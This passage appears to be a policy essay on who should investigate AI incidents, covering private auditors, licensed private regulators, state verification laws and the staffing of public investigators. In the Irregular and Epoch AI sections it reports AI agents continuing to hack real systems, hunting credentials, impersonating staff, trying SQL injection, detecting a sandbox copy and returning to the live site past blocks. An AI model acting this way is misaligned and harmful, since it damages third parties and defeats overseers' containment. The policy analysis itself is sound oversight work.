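Auditors can also have the skill to investigate incidents. METR does both kinds of work, and large accounting firms sell forensic investigations as well as annual audits, usually under separate contracts. AI auditing could develop the same way. A law that requires annual audits could also require each contract to include terms for investigating an incident. The developer would have to preserve evidence as soon as it discovered the incident, and the investigators could extend the period under examination, interview any employee and publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. If the regular auditor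 had approved the controls that failed, another firm would need to investigate.

Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to see the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a dangerous system. The article is about stopping AI systems, but investigators need much the same evidence after a failure. With this right, a private team would not have to rely on the developer's goodwill, but its access would come from the state rather than from the contract that supporters of private auditing find convenient.

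### When the evaluator is part of the incident

Several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests by Irregular, a private company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company, and said Irregular had misconfigured the test. Google also attributed intrusions by Gemini to tests with Irregular.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures that followed one customer's announcement on 30 July to the same problem in a single test scenario, which used a fictional name that matched a real internet domain. Irregular says it had fixed the problem before that announcement and waited to publish its account until the affected customers had commented.

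This courtesy to customers has a drawback, because each developer could examine only its own models, while Irregular was in a position to see that the cases were connected. An outside investigator with access to Irregular's records could have warned every customer at once and told the public that several apparently separate failures had a common cause. The state reporting laws place duties on developers, so an evaluator that spots such a connection may have no duty to report it. The federal agencies' practices cover evaluators but are voluntary.

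A faulty test explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some carried on after seeing evidence that the systems were real. Meta has an interest in emphasising the misconfiguration, and an evaluator in Irregular's position has an interest in emphasising the models' behaviour, so neither should decide how much each cause contributed.

OpenAI also had an incident during a hacking exercise that Irregular ran on 29 July. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will review its procedures for outside testing, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. That should reduce such accidents, but it does not settle who would investigate the next one. Governments would have to exclude the firm that ran the test, and perhaps firms that use the same test environments, which could leave few investigators to choose from.

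### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

In November two private organisations showed how much they could find out without a developer or a government in charge. Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, had been testing whether AI agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told the agents to find the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. It repeatedly instructed them never to give up, but did not tell them to hack anything.

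According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on 20 October for administrator credentials and private test logs. Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline through which agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had planted. They also tried an SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database through a website's input fields. Trajectory Labs found the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

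The two organisations moved the tests to a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the real site's address and went back to it. Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses the agents had used, but an agent reached the site through another one. From 26 October Epoch AI knowingly took part in further tests with internet access. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), a Polish news report.

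Both organisations then published accounts on the same day, though no law required them to. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs admitted that its procedures had been inadequate. It had run tests without consent, and its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Neely reports that Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

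The accounts are useful partly because each organisation had evidence the other lacked. Epoch AI had data on the traffic to its own website and Trajectory Labs had the transcripts, so each could check part of the other's account. Neely thinks both stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. They also disclosed quickly, taking about a month at most. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a ledger of 59 agent incidents compiled by the cybersecurity company Manifold Security, in which the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause.

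Trajectory Labs identified the agents as running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently. Neither group had Google's training records, so they could describe the prompts and the failures of supervision but could not say whether training had made the model more likely to behave this way. The victim was also unusually capable, since few organisations would notice an intruding agent, plant a decoy and invite it to write in.

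Other private investigators work without the cooperation of either side. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* series covers AI agent activity that leaves traces on the public internet. Transluce found that agents had tried and failed to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada saw no sign of a breach and that OpenAI was reviewing the finding. Transluce did not need an invitation from a developer, and no developer could edit the result. But public traces provide limited information. In October, Transluce's volunteers described a possible new agent task that involved searching historical newspapers across five archives. They could not identify the model or its operator, so they did not know which company to ask for the logs.

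## The case for licensed private regulators that compete

An auditor checks a developer against rules that somebody else wrote. In a regulatory market, a private firm would write the technical rules itself, monitor the developer and fine it for breaking them. Government would decide what the rules had to achieve and which firms could sell the service.

Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea for AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) presented the first version while Clark was at OpenAI, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) presents the latest. Hadfield and Clark both have an interest in how the idea fares. Anthropic might have to buy such services, and Hadfield's curriculum vitae (Hadfield, 2026) lists part-time research at Google and a post as senior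 adviser to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea to state legislatures. They are still candid about its weaknesses.

### The technical and democratic deficits

Hadfield and Clark want to remedy two faults in existing AI regulation. The first, a technical deficit, is that the rules don't specify in enough detail how AI systems must perform. Under Canada's toy safety rules, by contrast, a plush toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written a comparable test for a "robust" AI system. The EU's AI Act and NIST's voluntary framework call for developers to assess their risks but don't specify how to measure a risk or how much is acceptable.

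The second fault is a democratic deficit. Governments have tended to leave the missing detail to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mainly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. Hadfield and Clark accept this for screw threads or riverboat boilers, where everyone agrees on aims such as preventing explosions, but they object to engineers deciding what counts as discrimination, because that is a political choice and the engineers don't answer to voters. The standards are also difficult for the public to read. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them, under a licence that forbade sharing copies.

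The Hugging Face breach is more like the boiler. Few people think an AI agent should be free to break into another company's computers, so the technical deficit matters more for incidents of this kind. Voters might still disagree about how much delay and expense developers should bear to prevent them.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, *PNAS*, 2026) presents regulatory markets alongside two registers, one for frontier models and one for autonomous agents. Developers would tell the government in confidence about a model's size, the data they had used, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would have to check a model's registration, so the government could halt sales by suspending that registration. After an incident, an investigator could look up what the developer had known beforehand. But the duty to register would apply to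 models that a developer wanted to deploy, and Hadfield leaves open how far it should cover internal use. The internal model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack might therefore never have been registered.

### How the market would work

Clark and Hadfield illustrate the mechanism with commercial drones. Drones rely on image-recognition models, and an attacker can fool such a model with changes too small for a person to notice. In a well-known demonstration, a slightly altered photograph of a panda led a model to identify a gibbon with near certainty. A market for protection against these attacks would work as follows:

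1. Government sets an outcome. An aviation agency or a city might limit how often attacks on drones in use may succeed, without telling manufacturers how to build the software.
2. It licenses private regulators. Each applicant has to show that its methods achieve the outcome. A first licence might cover only one class of model, and one city could accept another's licence.
3. It obliges companies to buy. Drone makers, delivery firms and software suppliers must sign up with a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can change later.
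4. It measures the results. Regulators supply data and reports, and government audits them and stages attacks of its own to test their procedures.
5. It suspends, restricts or withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

The regulator would choose its own methods. It might help clients train their models to resist attacks, license the clients' engineers, or keep a secret set of attacks so that clients cannot prepare for them. Such defences are expensive and can make a drone worse at its job, so a regulator that found a cheaper method would win clients. In principle, regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than safety, because each would have to achieve the same outcome to keep its licence.

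The last step is the hardest to make credible. Clark and Hadfield point out that many American financial rules came to depend on the ratings of a few credit rating agencies, which made it difficult to threaten any agency with losing its approved status. Competition can also fail, as it has in England and Wales, where a 2007 law allowed several approved bodies to regulate legal services. Because a solicitor cannot easily become a barrister, the bodies barely compete and have changed their methods little. Clark and Hadfield suggest capping each regulator's market share and requiring it to hand over a client's test sets and results when the client leaves.

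### The argument from talent

A market could attract people and money that government cannot. Most of the people who understand how frontier models fail work for the companies that build them, and government pay is one obstacle to hiring them. Hadfield and Clark think higher public salaries would not be enough, because government engineers would still lack the incentives and support to invent new tools. A private regulator could pay market wages and let its founders profit from a good idea. The 2020 version gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI's safety team leaves to start such a business and turns its research into a service for the whole industry.

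Private regulators could also specialise. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven regulators check facial recognition systems for unequal treatment of different groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes panels to judge individual cases. Investors could back several approaches without knowing which would succeed, whereas a public agency might have to choose one. For frontier AI, one regulator might focus on isolating test environments and another on monitoring agents.

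The investment would go mostly into tools, such as better versions of the analysis agents that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI. A permanent firm could have tested and improved these tools on earlier cases, then used them for all its clients.

Licensed private regulators could also spread the cost across countries. Clark and Hadfield cite a medical device scheme in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single report from an approved private auditor. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when the scheme had 14 auditors. This is evidence that governments can share private auditors, but it is weaker evidence for private rule-making because the governments set the standards.

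Frontier AI has far fewer clients to share the cost. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to retain an IVO would probably cover only about five companies. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market. Five may not be enough either. If five regulators had one client each, a regulator that lost its client would go out of business. A regulator could find more clients among companies that use AI, but its staff would not learn much about reinforcement learning at OpenAI from checking a bank's chatbot.

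The small number of frontier developers also weakens another of Hadfield and Clark's arguments, that government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies. With five developers, supervising five regulators instead would save government little or nothing. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that government would still need its own technical experts. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports that a 2024 workshop of 33 specialists reached the same view and concluded that government also needs clearer safety goals and quicker procedures.

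The main benefit for an investigation may be that the regulator already knows the company. A regulator that had sampled OpenAI's agent activity throughout the spring might have seen the message board in May, and would at least have known in July which records existed. Clark and Hadfield also expect companies to share more data with a private regulator than with government, because a contract can restrict how the regulator uses the data.

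### What happens after a failure

Neither version of the proposal specifies who would investigate a serious incident. Hadfield and Clark discuss accidents mainly as something regulators should prevent and as a political danger to the market, since legislators might respond to a disaster by taking back control of the details.

Suppose a licensed regulator approves a developer's test environment and an agent then escapes from it. The regulator would already have data on the company and staff who know it, and its general powers to monitor the client might allow it to investigate. But nothing in the proposal would require it to investigate, preserve evidence or publish its findings. It would also have to judge its own approval, knowing that admitting a mistake could put its licence at risk and that criticising the client could lead the client to move to a rival.

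Government would investigate the regulator, since it issues the licence. Hadfield and Clark's examples of this oversight are mostly statistical. Officials might sample a bank's transactions for money laundering, or calculate how much a regulator of self-driving cars had contributed to excess accidents. A single serious breach would not provide enough data for this kind of analysis, so officials would have to reconstruct the event, then find out which tests the regulator had run and whether a competent rival would have caught the fault. They would need much the same expertise as the regulator, even though the market was supposed to supply that expertise.

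Hadfield and Andrew Freedman accept in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, published by Fathom, that private governance cannot do everything that government can. Investigating a failed regulator seems to be a task for government, but government has often neglected to supervise those to whom it delegates oversight. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the FAA had let manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. Clark and Hadfield cite an official review which found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 of these employees, had examined the work of nine in a year.

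Withdrawing a private regulator's licence could make the investigation harder. The regulator's other clients would all need a new one at once, and its staff might leave just as officials wanted to question them. The licence could address this by requiring the regulator to keep its records and cooperate with investigators even after losing the licence.

The proposal also leaves open whether rival regulators would share what they learned from incidents. Regulators would send data to government, and to a client's new regulator if the client switched. Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to watch their competitors and expose cheating, but that gives them no reason to warn a competitor about a fault. A regulator's knowledge of how agents escape would be part of what it sells, and its contracts might forbid it to discuss a client's failures.

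If the developers in the Irregular cases had used different regulators, each regulator might have seen only one misconfigured test and treated it as an isolated mistake. Government could connect such cases if every licence required prompt reports of incidents and near misses in a common format. It could then share the technical lessons with all regulators without naming the client. Regulators would lose some commercial advantage, but they could still compete on the quality and price of their tools.

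### Rewarding regulators for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, 2023) examines regulators' incentives using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when players copy those who do better. The players are private regulators and AI companies in a race. A company can take care, which slows it down, or cut corners, which gives it an advantage but risks a disaster, as well as a penalty if a regulator catches it. It can also take care only when its regulator is good at detecting companies that cut corners. A regulator can pay for better detection or save the money, and the government rewards it according to a rule announced in advance.

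A flat fee gives the regulator no financial reason to pay for better detection. Bova and colleagues warn that a bounty for each unsafe company caught can backfire, because companies learn to behave well under a capable regulator, which then catches nobody and earns nothing. They recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator should have detected.

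In an example with invented numbers, better tools cost a regulator 2 units and raise its chance of catching an unsafe company from 30% to 90%. The company cuts corners unless the regulator has these tools. The government discovers half of the violations the regulator misses.

| Government's payment | Regulator's expected income with the tools | Without the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 |
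| Bounty of 10 for catching an unsafe company | 0 − 2 = −2 | 30% × 10 = 3 |
| Vigilant payment of 10, lost if government discovers a miss | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − (70% × 50% × 10) = 6.5 |

When companies adapt to their regulator, only the vigilant payment makes the tools worth buying. If a company cuts corners whatever its regulator does, the bounty also makes them worth buying, because the regulator earns 9 − 2 = 7 with the tools and 3 without them. The bounty then works better than a flat fee, which still rewards the regulator for not buying the tools.

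The vigilant payment depends on government's ability to find violations the regulator missed. With these numbers, the regulator would do better without the tools if government discovered fewer than about 29% of them. A government with no investigators of its own could easily fall below that threshold, and it would then be paying a flat fee in practice.

In Hadfield and Clark's market, clients pay the regulators, so the closest equivalent to paying for vigilance is to let regulators keep their licence unless government discovers that they missed something serious. Clark and Hadfield also mention giving better regulators temporary exclusive access to part of the market. Government should not base that reward on the number of violations a regulator catches, because that would recreate the problem with the bounty. The game shows a mistake that a legislature could easily make, though it is much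 simpler than a real market and cannot predict how OpenAI or its regulator would behave.

### Judging regulators when disasters are rare

The worst outcomes from frontier AI may be so rare that counting them cannot distinguish a good regulator from a lucky one, whereas a drone agency could count successful attacks. Even if each of five developers had a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of four years passing without one. To rule out a yearly risk of one in a thousand per developer with 95% confidence, government would need about 3,000 years of records without a catastrophe, adding all the developers' years together.

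Hadfield and Clark partly answer this objection with an example about biological weapons. Government would license firms to test whether frontier models could help terrorists make certain toxins. A group of experts would decide whether a firm's methods justified "high confidence" that a model could resist the best available attempts to get such help. The group would review the firms often at first and develop more specific requirements or measurements over time.

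Expert judgment is a sensible starting point, and other fields rely on it for rare dangers. But "high confidence" is as vague as the terms Hadfield and Clark criticise in existing rules. Its meaning would become clear only as the experts decided cases, and they would have to understand frontier models at least as well as the firms applying for licences do.

Government could also test regulators directly, as Hadfield and Clark suggest for drones. An agency might hide records of an escape among ordinary agent transcripts and see how quickly each regulator found them. It could repeat this every few months, without waiting for a disaster. But officials can only include problems they have thought of, which is also a weakness of Anthropic's tests before release.

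Near misses and lesser incidents provide more data. Government could measure how often agents left their test environments, how long staff took to notice and whether the remedy worked. But nobody knows how closely these figures track the risk of catastrophe. A regulator judged on the number of incidents would also have a reason to report fewer. It would be safer to penalise regulators for incidents they concealed or should have caught than for those they reported.

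A thorough investigation of one serious incident could reveal more about a regulator than years of clean records. Investigators might find that the regulator had warned the developer and been ignored, or that it had accepted whatever transcripts the company chose to provide. The objection is therefore a good reason not to license regulators on outcome statistics alone, but it does not rule out a regulatory market. Such a market would, however, depend more on public investigators than its supporters usually suggest.

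### California and Connecticut

California and Connecticut have each enacted part of the idea. California's SB 813 changed considerably along the way. As proposed, it would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits over harm by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. By January 2026 the bill, sponsored by Fathom, would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

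The governor signed the bill on 9 September, as the enacted text in GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026) confirms, although AI Frontiers wrote that it had failed. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* says the version that passed directs the state to create a framework for qualifying and designating IVOs, which would assess AI models, their risks and their safeguards. The governor signed AB 1405, the bill for a registry of AI auditors, on the same day, according to CIO Dive.

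A designation identifies the organisations the state considers qualified. To create a regulatory market in Hadfield and Clark's sense, the state would also have to require developers to hire one of them. Without that requirement or some legal advantage to being assessed, a developer that expected a bad assessment could decline to buy one.

Connecticut enacted a law in the spring that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot planned for 2027 to 2030. Certification by an IVO would strengthen a company's position in court but would not make it immune from liability. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under such schemes, and would prefer compulsory insurance.

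The pilot could show whether enough capable organisations apply, what they charge, and whether the department will reject weak ones. It may show less about investigations, since four years could pass without a certified company causing serious harm. In the meantime, the department could give every IVO the same records of an invented incident and compare their accounts of the cause. If a certified company did cause harm, a lawsuit might lead to the first close examination of an IVO's work, because the two sides would have to argue about how much the certificate should count.

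## Whether enough qualified investigators exist, and who can hire them

Public agencies, private auditors and licensed regulators would all need people who can reconstruct an agent's actions, rerun a model and question the engineers responsible for it. Nobody knows how many such people there are. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 LawAI report on bringing outside experts into the US government during an AI crisis, maps where AI security specialists work. LawAI calls its map of those outside government a best guess, partly because companies rarely disclose who they employ. The government has no complete list of its own specialists either.

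A shortage of qualified investigators would likely have four causes: few people have the skills, government pays less than industry, hiring and security clearance take months, and conflict-of-interest rules can exclude people who own shares in AI companies. Higher salaries would do little to fix the last two.

### Staff and budgets

CAISI, the federal testing centre now known as CAISSI, had just over 20 staff when LawAI wrote its report. In October 2026, the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported departures the following month but gave no new total. UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the US centre in the summer, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

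The budgets are even further apart. CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, while Mint's *AI oversight* puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. On 30 November, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* still gave the $10 million figure for CAISI and put it at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's ratio is closer to one-sixth because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. In October, the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

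| Body | Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Staff | Slightly over 20 | November 2025 |
| CAISSI | Annual allocation, without the loan | $10 million | November 2026 |
| UK AISI | Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Summer 2026 |
| UK AISI | Annual budget | About £66 million | 2026 |
| UK AISI | Usual offer to forensics specialists | £65,000 to £145,000 | August 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Planned staff, all professions | More than 140 | May 2024 |
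| METR | Commitments raised in six months | About $71 million | August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | People assigned to OpenAI | Six | November 2026 |

The table shows that the US government spends far less on this work than the British government does, but not who employs the most potential investigators. It has no technical headcount for any of the public bodies, and no total staff or pay scale for METR. The European Commission's plan for the AI Office included lawyers, economists and administrators, so it gives little indication of how many people there could read an agent's transcripts.

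### What the jobs pay

Top researchers at frontier developers can earn more than $1 million a year, and sometimes more than $10 million, according to LawAI. In 2025 the US government could pay a temporary expert or consultant no more than about $163,000 a year. Most people who could work on an investigation earn less than the top researchers, so the pay gap is usually smaller. But it widens with seniority, and an investigation needs senior people to lead it.

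The UK pays its specialists more by adding an allowance to the ordinary civil service salary. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour lists a base salary of £74,605 at the highest level, plus a technical allowance of £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level. This package is worth more than the American limit for temporary experts, but far less than a top researcher could earn at a developer.

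UK AISI has still recruited people from the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who joined to lead its research, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. The institute offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and a direct line to the prime minister's office. These hires show that some well-paid people will take a large pay cut for work they consider important if the employer has some freedom over pay, but not how many others declined. CAISI, with much less money, attracted Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. A small team of very good people seems possible even on American government pay, but a few prominent recruits are weak evidence that a government could staff several investigations at once.

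With the British forensics notice, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best-funded government body in the field, was collecting names for part of this work rather than filling a current vacancy. It wanted to hear from researchers who had ideas for investigating the agents that would exist more than a year later, and whose skills did not fit any of its existing teams. It promised to contact them if a suitable job arose. In October the notice was still one of eight on AISI's job board, and at least half of those were similar invitations.

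### How scarce the skills are

LawAI divides AI security expertise into eight categories. An inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face breach would draw on at least four: testing models, studying how agents interact, digital forensics, and understanding how organisations manage risk. Few people are expert in more than one, and LawAI's interviewees said people with world-class expertise in both AI and a neighbouring field are exceedingly rare. One interviewee said the government's cyber agencies were acutely short of people who could manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity.

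A team can bring different specialists together, but they need time to understand one another. LawAI expects this to take far longer than a crisis lasts. An investigation can give them more time, but the first days matter most for preserving evidence. Specialists who had practised together on an old case would waste less of those days.

The pool of potential investigators looks larger if it includes people who could learn the work. Frontier developers employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and universities and nonprofits employ more. LawAI also points to independent researchers who have made useful contributions with only a bachelor's degree but might be rejected by ordinary government hiring filters. Some of the apparent shortage may therefore come from employers screening for degrees and long résumés instead of testing applicants' skills.

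Whether there are enough investigators also depends on how many incidents happen at once. Suppose five serious incidents happen in a year, and each needs eight specialists for three months. If the work is spread evenly over the year, ten full-time specialists could do it. If all five incidents happen at once, it would take forty. Simultaneous incidents are plausible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI were all examining incidents involving their own tests in late July 2026.

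A government might manage to hire ten good investigators, but it would struggle to hire forty and would have little for them to do in a quiet year. This is the best argument for surge capacity, meaning outside experts whom the government has cleared and contracted in advance and can call in at short notice. LawAI adds, correctly, that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be too expensive, but investigating a handful of incidents a year wouldn't require that many permanent staff.

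### Slow hiring and slow clearance

METR and Redwood's investigators took nine days to reach OpenAI, and the US government could hardly have hired them in that time. LawAI compares the ways the government can bring in outsiders without an ordinary hiring competition.

| Route | Who is eligible? | How long does it take? | Main problem for an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | Excludes employees of for-profit companies |
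| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Possibly fast, though internal reviews can slow it | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
| Schedule A appointment, for jobs exempt from normal competition | Often anyone, depending on the category | Usually weeks or months | Some categories allow only 30 to 60 days |
| Order under an existing contract | The contractor's staff | Weeks, or up to two months | The contract itself takes months to set up |

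The first route suits METR, a nonprofit. The government, the lending organisation or a charitable donor can pay the person's salary, and the assignment can last two years, with a possible two-year extension. The agency must first certify that the lending organisation is eligible, and it can do so only when it has a particular person to bring in. The certification is then permanent and may apply across the government. An agency could therefore bring in one METR employee for a small project now, to avoid waiting for certification after an incident. A private testing company such as Irregular could not use this route.

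Agencies cannot use experts and consultants to do the work of regular employees or make up for a shortage of staff. An agency with no investigators could argue that it needed an outsider for an unusual job, but this would be harder to argue for an agency whose permanent team was overloaded. Schedule A allows more overlap with regular work, but its shorter appointments might end too soon. METR's investigation of Anthropic has an initial term of eight weeks, which would barely fit into a 60-day appointment.

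LawAI suggests that Congress create a special authority for hiring AI security experts during a crisis, or that the government's personnel office add a new Schedule A category. Congress could also let companies lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, with safeguards against undue influence. For investigations, a new hiring authority would be better than letting developers lend staff, because a developer's employee would have to decide whether their own employer or a competitor was at fault. The authority could cover independent researchers and employees of evaluation companies but exclude current employees of frontier developers.

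Security clearance can take longer than hiring. Access to Secret information usually takes several months, and access to Top Secret information that needs special handling takes at least six months, often a year or more. Agencies don't always accept one another's clearances promptly, and some are far stricter than others about past drug use. People who are not US citizens cannot get a clearance, although most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. An expert who joined three months after an incident might find that the developer had already deleted the logs.

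But LawAI was writing about national security crises, in which responders may have to see classified intelligence. The Hugging Face investigators mainly needed access to trade secrets, which an agency could protect with background checks and confidentiality rules. A civilian investigation agency could require clearances only for the few staff who deal with the intelligence services. That is less likely under the present federal arrangement, because the Director of National Intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force and the NSA receives voluntary incident reports. If investigators have to use those agencies' offices and databases, they may need clearances even when the evidence is not classified.

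UK AISI's rules are more flexible. Successful applicants need a criminal record check and a basic security check, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. Some jobs require further vetting, but the institute encourages people of any nationality to apply. For work that requires clearance, LawAI recommends more staff for background investigations, wider use of temporary clearances and consistent rules on drug use. It also recommends clearing experts in advance while they stay in their normal jobs. Clearing them in advance would save the most time after an incident, but each first-time Top Secret clearance costs the government more than $5,000, and some of those experts might never serve.

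### Shares in AI companies

Developers often pay employees partly in shares or rights to shares, which they may keep after they leave. A US criminal law forbids federal employees to take a substantial personal part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. Someone who still owned OpenAI shares could not normally help a federal agency investigate OpenAI. Shares in a competitor might raise the same problem if the findings were likely to help the competitor.

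An employee could sell the shares, but LawAI thinks few people would want to for an appointment of a few weeks. Shares in a private company can also be difficult to sell quickly. The government can designate people who serve for only part of a year as Special Government Employees, who face fewer conflict-of-interest restrictions. The main criminal conflict-of-interest law still applies to them, though they can sometimes get a waiver.

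Some restrictions continue after the job ends. A former federal employee can never represent anyone before the government in a specific case they worked on substantially, if the government is still involved in it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns its staff that they will have to stay out of such a case altogether when they return to the university. If an evaluator were similarly cautious, a researcher who spent two months on a federal investigation might be unable to work on the same incident for their employer afterward.

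LawAI points out that short appointments leave people fewer opportunities to act on a conflict. This argument is reasonable for emergency responders, whose main job is to stop an attack, but weaker for investigators, because even a short investigation can produce a finding about the cause that affects a company's value, its lawsuits and its treatment by regulators. Exempting only minor shareholdings, such as those in a diversified fund, would be safer than exempting all short-term staff.

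Conflict-of-interest rules do not apply to contractors in the same way as to government employees, which is one reason an agency might prefer contracts. The agency would need to add conditions to the contract, such as full disclosure of shareholdings and a ban on working for the developer during the investigation. Otherwise, it could legally hire investigators who still have conflicts of interest.

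A past job can be a barrier even when the law permits the appointment. Collin Burns had to resign as CAISI's director in April, days after taking the job, when the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to the *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Experts from developers may be less willing to join if they think this could happen to them.

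### Whether a private market adds investigators or only moves them

Supporters of a regulatory market expect private regulators to recruit people whom government cannot afford. At first, however, those regulators would have to hire from the same developers, evaluators, universities and public agencies as everyone else. If a regulator hired someone away from UK AISI by doubling their pay, the total number of investigators would stay the same. Existing specialists might benefit most, because their salaries would rise.

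Moving people between employers can still be useful, depending on which jobs they leave. A researcher who left a developer's product team for a private regulator would increase the number of people overseeing AI. Someone who left its safety team would too, but the developer might then miss the warning signs of the next incident. Supporters of private regulators therefore need to show that these regulators can attract people who would not otherwise work on AI safety.

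METR did, or was due to do, much of the investigative work that private organisations took on in 2026, at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. This may be due more to its reputation than to a lack of alternatives, since a developer or government agency that wants the public to trust its account will choose an organisation the public has heard of. Either way, several important inquiries depend on one nonprofit that competes with developers for staff. If two of METR's senior investigators left, more than one inquiry could slow down.

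A private market could train new investigators if it offered steady work. A firm with annual contracts can pair a junior analyst with an experienced one and spread the cost over several clients, while a firm paid only after a disaster cannot plan that way. Compulsory audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, would bring in regular income, but junior staff would learn to audit rather than investigate. Contracts that also covered near misses would give them practice in investigating.

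Even then, firms might train too few people, because a developer could hire trainees away as soon as they became useful, and the firm that had paid for their training would get little in return. Public agencies have the same problem, and usually pay less. Government could pay for training places at private firms as well as in its own agencies, on condition that the trainees were available for public investigations for a few years. The case for private hiring is therefore better in the long run than in the next year or two, though private hiring would probably still need public money.

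### Ways to increase the supply

Special pay would help most with the permanent core of a government agency, and the House proposal to enlarge CAISSI's budget would allow it. The larger budget matters as much as the permission, because twelve investigators on $500,000 each would cost $6 million a year, more than half of CAISSI's current allocation, before paying for computers or the centre's existing work. A separate bill would raise the centre's annual funding to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, but Transformer reports that a House rule stopped attempts to put more than $20 million in the bill.

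Fixed-term appointments could bring in people who would not make a career in government. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. The experience would attract researchers and be useful to their later employers. But people may leave just as they become good at the job. A two-year appointment might cover only one or two major investigations, and an investigator who hoped to join a developer afterwards might avoid offending it. Overlapping appointments and a permanent manager for each case would preserve some knowledge.

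Secondments, in which an employer lends someone temporarily, make the move less risky for the employee. The best lenders for an investigation would be universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE. Those centres already have government contracts and many staff with security clearances. LawAI considers the centres the government's most accessible source of help, though too small to meet the need on their own. Developers have more people with current experience of frontier models, but would probably want them back during an emergency.

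LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would keep their normal jobs, get clearance in advance and train together regularly. During a crisis, they would receive pay and job protection like military reservists. This would solve much of the timing problem, but conflicts of interest could rule out some reservists. After an incident at OpenAI, for example, the agency would have to exclude OpenAI's staff and probably those of its competitors, since OpenAI could reasonably object to Google engineers reading its training records. A reserve for investigations should therefore recruit mainly from outside the frontier developers.

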